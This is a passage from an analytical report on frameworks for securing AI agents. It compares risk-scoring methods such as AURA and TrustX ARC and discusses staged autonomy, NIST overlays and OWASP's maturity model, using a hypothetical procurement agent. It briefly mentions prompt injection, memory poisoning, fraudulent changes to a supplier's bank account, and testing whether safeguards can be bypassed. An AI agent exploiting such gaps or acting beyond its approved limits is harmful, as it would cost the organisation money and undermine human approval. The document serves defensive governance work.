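A company can still use a low coverage score in a category to see where it needs a second source, and non-determinism seems to be a real gap, since even the best framework averages only 1.68. But the percentage measures what documents discuss. To learn how much protection a framework gives, researchers would have to apply it to some agents, leave similar agents without it, and attack both groups.

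The choice of criteria can matter even more when authors grade their own work. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* compares frameworks on seven dimensions, including content safety, multi-agent systems and the use of images or sound as well as text. Cisco's framework gets a "Yes" on all seven, while MITRE ATLAS, NIST's attack taxonomy and OWASP's lists get one each. Several of the dimensions match the principles behind the design of Cisco's framework, so a high score was almost guaranteed.

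### What agreement among frameworks shows

The 16 frameworks in this comparison have many common roots, so their agreement on a threat such as memory poisoning would be weaker evidence of its importance than agreement among 16 teams that had studied agents separately. US government bodies wrote or co-wrote ten of the 16, and three of those apply the same five ethical principles from the Defense Department. NIST's profile for generative AI is a companion to its AI Risk Management Framework. The Defense Department's guide to AI cyber security builds on the same NIST framework and takes its threats from MITRE ATLAS.

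The more specialised documents are also linked. ATFAA-SHIELD and Cisco's protocol analysis share an author, and the Cisco analysis uses MAESTRO, which is also part of the OWASP suite. Outside the 16, Arora and Hastings checked MAAIS against ATLAS, and two researchers worked on both 4C and the September 2026 taxonomy.

Borrowing from earlier frameworks often makes sense because it spares each team from starting again and gives customers and suppliers a common vocabulary. Teams may also have checked what they borrowed. But when three other documents take a threat from ATLAS, the four listings are not four independent pieces of evidence for it.

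Frameworks inherit omissions in the same way. ATLAS catalogues what attackers do, so a framework that takes its threats from ATLAS may have no category for an agent that pays an invoice twice by mistake. If several frameworks leave out such mistakes, their agreement is weak evidence of how often the mistakes happen.

Agreement is more convincing when it comes from different kinds of evidence. Memory poisoning follows from a diagram of the procurement agent, and researchers have also demonstrated it in experiments. Only the diagram and a similar entry in an AI-generated list support the Friday invoice risk. This weaker evidence still justifies checking what the payment system does when nobody answers, which should take only a few minutes.

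## Using a framework to decide what an agent may do

A company with a good list of risks still has to decide whether its procurement agent may pay an invoice on its own. Scores, risk tiers and written requirements can help, but two methods can lead to opposite decisions about the same payment, so the company needs to know how each works.

### From a risk list to a decision

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and choosing safeguards to match. For the procurement agent, the work could go like this:

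1. Describe the deployment, including the agent's tools, data and memory, and everyone who can send it text. The agencies also suggest asking whether the job needs an agent at all. An ordinary script can pay the same rent every month, and some low-value processes can simply be dropped.
2. List the agent's actions and score each one.
3. Choose safeguards for the actions with worrying scores.
4. Test the safeguards by trying to get past them.
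5. Grant, limit or refuse autonomy for each action, and set a date to review the decision.

The scores below are invented. They run from 1 to 5 and describe each action before any safeguards.

| Action | Likelihood of error or attack | Impact | Difficulty of undoing it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft a payment recommendation | 3 | 1 | 1 | Grant |
| Pay up to €5,000 to a confirmed account | 2 | 2 | 4 | Grant, with a daily limit of €20,000 |
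| Pay more than €5,000 to a confirmed account | 2 | 4 | 4 | Limit: a person approves each payment |
| Change a supplier's bank account | 3 | 5 | 5 | Refuse: an employee does it after phoning the supplier |

Scoring each action separately lets the company keep the agent for drafting even if it refuses to let the agent touch bank details.

Likelihood is the hardest column to fill in. Public incident records don't give failure rates, and the results of attack tests depend heavily on the attacker. The company knows much more about impact and reversibility, because it sets the payment limits itself and can change them. A daily limit reduces the impact of a fraud, and holding each payment for 24 hours makes a mistake easier to undo. Both measures help even if the company's estimate of likelihood is badly wrong.

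For step 4, a tester could log in as the agent and try to change a bank account. If the change goes through, the company has asked the agent not to make such changes but hasn't prevented them. The agencies add that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when an action needs human approval.

### Why averages mislead

Many scoring methods combine several scores into one number. Suppose that changing a bank account scores 1 for data sensitivity, 1 for the number of people affected, 1 for the number of systems involved and 5 for difficulty of undoing it. The average is:

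(1 + 1 + 1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 2

An action that scores 2 on every dimension also averages 2, although nothing about it is very dangerous. A critical-dimension rule separates the two actions by using each one's highest score instead of its average, so the bank account change counts as a 5 and the other action as a 2.

This rule works for scores that describe how bad the harm could be, but not for likelihood. For example, an agent that often writes clumsy sentences in its drafts would score 5 for likelihood but only 1 for impact, and the problem wouldn't require calling a manager.

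### How AURA combines scores

Satta Chiris and Mishra (2025), in *AURA*, propose a method based on a weighted average. An LLM works out the context of a planned action, picks the relevant dimensions of risk, such as privacy or consent, and scores the action from 0 to 1 on each. People can correct the results. The total is called gamma:

γ = Σ_d u_d × (Σ_c p_c|d × s_c,d)

normalised γ = 100 × γ ÷ Σ_d u_d

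The variable s is the score on dimension d in context c, such as an untrusted website. The weight p is the importance of that context within the dimension, and u is the importance of the dimension. Under the sample thresholds, the system approves actions below 30 automatically, applies safeguards between 30 and 60, and sends anything higher to a person.

If four equally weighted dimensions score 0, 0, 0 and 1, normalised γ is 25. The system would then approve the action automatically, even though one dimension has the highest possible score.

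Satta Chiris and Mishra anticipate this problem and also measure how unevenly the risk is spread. In this example the standard deviation is about 0.43, which their formula converts to a concentration of 87 out of 100. They recommend reviewing outliers when the average is low and the spread is high. However, their sample thresholds use only the average, so a company has to add a rule that acts on the spread, which AURA allows.

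The choice of weights can also hide a danger. One suggested split gives 50% of the weight to core dimensions, 40% to industry-specific dimensions and 10% to action-specific ones. If a new bank account counts as an action-specific danger, it can add at most 10 points to the score. The core dimensions come from a comparison of 11 governance frameworks, in which accountability, transparency and fairness were among the most common. These are reasonable concerns for AI in general, but they help little in judging whether an invoice is fraudulent.

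The paper illustrates the method with an agent that signs up for websites. One sign-up on an untrusted site scores 58, so the agent pauses, confirms which email address to use and asks for verification. A score of 60 would have sent the case to a person. Nothing in the example shows that 60 is the right threshold. The paper lists fewer unintended registrations as one of the benefits but gives no measurements.

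AURA can also store a user's preferences. If the user keeps approving sign-ups, the agent can complete later low-risk ones without asking. This saves time, but a tired employee who approves everything would train the system to stop asking.

### How TrustX ARC assigns tiers

Liu and colleagues' TrustX ARC framework sorts agents into risk tiers using a critical-dimension rule. An agent is high risk if any of its twelve scores is 3 or if it works with full autonomy. Otherwise, it is medium risk if its highest score is 2 and low risk if every score is 1.

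They also calculate an average to help separate low from medium risk at a threshold of 1.5, but it can never change the tier. An average of 1.5 requires at least one score of 2 or more, and that score already puts the agent in the medium tier or above.

The twelve dimensions describe what the agent can reach and do, how much it remembers, how far damage could spread and so on, but none measures likelihood. Taking away some of the procurement agent's powers could therefore lower its tier, but adding a filter that stops most malicious emails would not. Leaving out likelihood is defensible, given how hard it is to estimate, but it departs from the joint guidance.

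The worked examples show how much a score depends on who assigns it. Liu and colleagues place a typical transaction agent, which can make purchases and payments, in the medium tier. They give it 1 for action authority, although their rubric gives 3 to an agent with full authority to carry out transactions. A 3 would raise its average only from 1.25 to 1.42, but would move it to the high tier. They also score it as fully reversible, which is optimistic because money sent to a fraudster may not be recoverable.

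None of the seven example agents is rated low risk. Even a tool that only suggests code while a programmer types is rated medium, partly because it remembers the current session. The transaction agent is in the same tier.

| | AURA | TrustX ARC |
|---|---|---|
| What receives a score | One action at a time | A whole agent |
| Who scores it | An LLM, with corrections from people | A person answering a questionnaire |
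| How scores combine | Weighted average | The highest score decides |
| Effect of one extreme score | The average can hide it, though the spread reveals it | The agent goes into the high tier |
| Evidence in the paper | One sample case | Hypothetical examples |

Under ARC, the procurement agent would probably score 3 on action authority, system reach, long-term memory and ways for data to leave. The company would have to lower all four scores to move the agent to the medium tier. The agent could then draft payments from invoices that an employee had saved in an internal folder, with no memory between sessions and no outgoing email. Lowering only three of the scores would make the agent much safer without changing its tier, so the company should keep the individual scores as well as the tier.

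ARC gives a system of several agents the highest tier of any member. This stops a company from hiding a risky agent among harmless ones. The tier can still understate the danger, because a team may make worse safety choices than a single agent, as in the sepsis experiment.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring is subjective and that strict tiers may discourage useful tools. They argue that early warnings lead to better safeguards and, more convincingly, that low scores elsewhere should not offset one serious risk. A company could use ARC's rule to choose which agents need close review, then score individual actions as AURA does, with a fixed rule that sends any action with an extreme impact score to a person.

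### Whether to use agents only for low-risk tasks

The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to grant them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. Taken literally, this advice rules out the procurement agent in their own scenario, because it handles contracts and payments.

There is a good case for such caution, since prompt injection remains unsolved and tests of single agents can miss failures that arise when agents interact. The agencies think current evaluation methods are so limited that reliable validation is "nearly impossible". A company that cannot measure the chance of failure can still choose tasks where failure would do little harm. The agencies put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency while standards and tests are immature, and their advice is meant for that period.

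The objection is that organisations already use agents for consequential work and need rules for it. The agencies themselves observe that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, and support "mission-critical capabilities". Advice to stick to harmless tasks gives organisations in that position little help. A strict ban may also lead people to hide their use of agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026) reports that OWASP's John Sotiropoulos, speaking at a security conference in June, called people "hiding and not doing AI" a vulnerability.

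The rest of the guidance partly addresses the objection by including approval rules for high-stakes actions and controls to stop an agent approved for low-risk work from moving into riskier work by itself. These measures would be unnecessary if every organisation followed the main advice.

The agencies set no threshold for "low-risk". Under ARC, an agent that remembers a single session is above the low tier, so applying the agencies' advice using ARC's tiers would rule out most agents. It makes more sense to apply the advice to each action an agent takes without approval. The procurement agent could then prepare large payments but not send them without approval. This is looser than the agencies' wording, and a company that adopts it should record who accepted the extra risk.

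### Widening access in stages

The agencies recommend giving an agent limited access at first, then gradually increasing its independence while people continue to supervise it. Evaluation should continue throughout, so that the organisation can reduce access after a failure as well as extend it after success.

ARC includes five levels of autonomy, which Feng and colleagues devised and named after the user's role. For the procurement agent, they might look like this:

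| User's role | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| Operator | Fetch a contract when an employee asks for it |
| Collaborator | Check an invoice together with an employee, who makes the payment |
| Consultant | Work through the week's invoices and ask the employee about preferences or unclear cases |
| Approver | Pay up to €5,000 to confirmed accounts, and ask before paying more |
| Observer | Pay any invoice while the employee only monitors |

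The company doesn't have to reach the last level. For payments, stopping at "approver" is probably sensible.

A good record at one level is weaker evidence than it seems. If the agent handles 800 invoices in four weeks without a wrong payment, its error rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ 800, or 0.375%, at 95% confidence. At 200 invoices a week, that would mean 39 wrong payments a year. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, the company would need about 30,000 invoices without an error, which would take nearly three years.

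The calculation also assumes that future invoices will resemble past ones. A fraudster can wait until the company raises the payment limit, and the developer may replace the model well before the three years end. Liu and colleagues recommend a new assessment whenever an agent's capabilities, tools or setting change. The company should therefore set each new limit mainly by how much it can afford to lose, and only secondarily by the agent's record.

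### Turning categories into requirements

An auditor cannot check for "excessive access" until somebody writes down what access is allowed. An overlay can do this by adapting a general catalogue of controls to a particular kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* describes a project to write overlays for five uses of AI, including single agents and multi-agent systems.

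The table shows how this could work for the procurement agent. The controls are in SP 800-53, while the requirements and tests are invented.

| Category | Existing control | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build | Provenance | The developer records the source and fingerprint of every tool description | Edit a description and see whether the release stops |
| Configuration | Least privilege | The agent's login cannot change contracts | Try to change one with that login |
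| Runtime | Information flow enforcement | The payment tool rejects account numbers taken from emails | Send an invoice with a new account number |
| Ecosystem | Service identification and authentication | The payment agent accepts requests only from registered agents | Send a request from an unregistered agent |
| Accountability | Content of audit records | Every payment record identifies who requested and approved it | Pick a payment and find both names |

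A pass shows only that the control worked in that test. The runtime requirement, for example, would not catch a false amount on an invoice from a real supplier.

Infosecurity Magazine describes a different approach, a maturity model that OWASP published in June 2026. The model compares the kinds of agent an organisation uses with how well it governs them. The six kinds range from "shadow AI" that employees use without approval, through vendors' assistants, to agents the organisation has built itself. The four levels of governance range from no recognition of agent risks to continuous oversight with automatic enforcement.

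A grid of the two uses green where governance matches the agent, yellow where the security team may not see everything, and red where governance is inadequate. An organisation whose agent falls in a red cell should either add controls designed for agents or reduce the agent's permissions until its existing controls are enough. For example, if the company monitors its self-built procurement agent only once a month, it could remove the agent's payment rights until it has live monitoring.

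The model is simple enough for a busy team to use, which Sotiropoulos says was part of the aim. But its six kinds mainly describe who built an agent and how, rather than what it can do, so a self-built agent that books meeting rooms ranks above a vendor's assistant that can read every contract. Shadow AI is at the bottom of the scale, although an organisation cannot control an agent it doesn't know about. A company should therefore combine the grid with scores for individual actions.

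### What is available and whom it binds

NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) covers work that began in February. The work has three parts: voluntary guidelines to support industry-led standards, open protocols that let agents work together, and research on identity and security testing. NIST wants the tests to help consumers compare agents and help engineers design protocols.

| Work | What is available | Whether it binds anyone |
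|---|---|---|
| Joint guidance | The full text, since May 2026 | No, it is advice |
| NIST's agent overlays | A concept paper from August 2025; both agent overlays were still only proposed on 20 October 2026 | No, there was no agent overlay to apply |
| NIST's standards initiative | A programme of research, consultation and guidelines | No, its guidelines are voluntary |
| OWASP's maturity model | A published model | No, OWASP is not a regulator |

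NIST has developed the overlays slowly. In October, the only draft it offered was an outline for predictive AI that it had published in January. US federal agencies must use SP 800-53 controls for their own information systems, so a finished agent overlay could matter more to them than to private companies. NIST does not say whether agencies will have to use it.

NIST has made more progress on other parts of its work, including the identity tenets that Booth published in October. It also intends its November draft on attacks to inform later standards and practice guides for managing the security of AI systems.

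Companies can make a requirement binding without waiting for a regulator. The buyer of a procurement agent can write the five requirements in the table above into the purchase contract and refuse delivery if the agent fails a test. Liu and colleagues similarly hope that organisations will use ARC when they buy agents and approve deployments.

### Whether adopting a framework reduces harm

A test of one safeguard cannot show how much a whole framework helps. For example, Anthropic's test of its injection probes is good evidence that the probes stop many attacks, but it doesn't measure how many companies would install them because of a framework, or how much of those companies' losses comes from injection attacks.

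An invented calculation shows how quickly the benefit can shrink. Suppose a safeguard prevents 80% of the losses from one kind of attack, that kind causes 60% of all losses, and half of the companies that adopt the framework install the safeguard properly. If the companies are otherwise similar, total losses fall by:

0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.24, or 24%

A framework could also do more good than any single safeguard, for example by leading a company to withhold payment rights from an agent. A laboratory test of safeguards would not measure that benefit.

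Neither AURA nor ARC comes with evidence that its adopters suffer less harm. Satta Chiris and Mishra cite a 2025 review by Ribeiro and colleagues that found a lack of empirically validated governance tools. They also cite a finding that fewer than 10% of organisations report having robust AI governance frameworks. That figure measures self-reported adoption, so it can't be used to judge whether the frameworks work.

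Simply comparing adopters with other companies could mislead in either direction. Careful companies may be more likely to adopt a framework and would probably have had fewer losses anyway. Adopters may also keep better logs and so find more incidents, which would make them look worse.

A fairer study could introduce a framework in a company's departments at different, randomly chosen times. Researchers would count wrong payments per 10,000 invoices in every department, using the same outside audit before and after the change. They would also need to record delayed payments and staff time, because a department could reduce wrong payments by holding back legitimate ones too.
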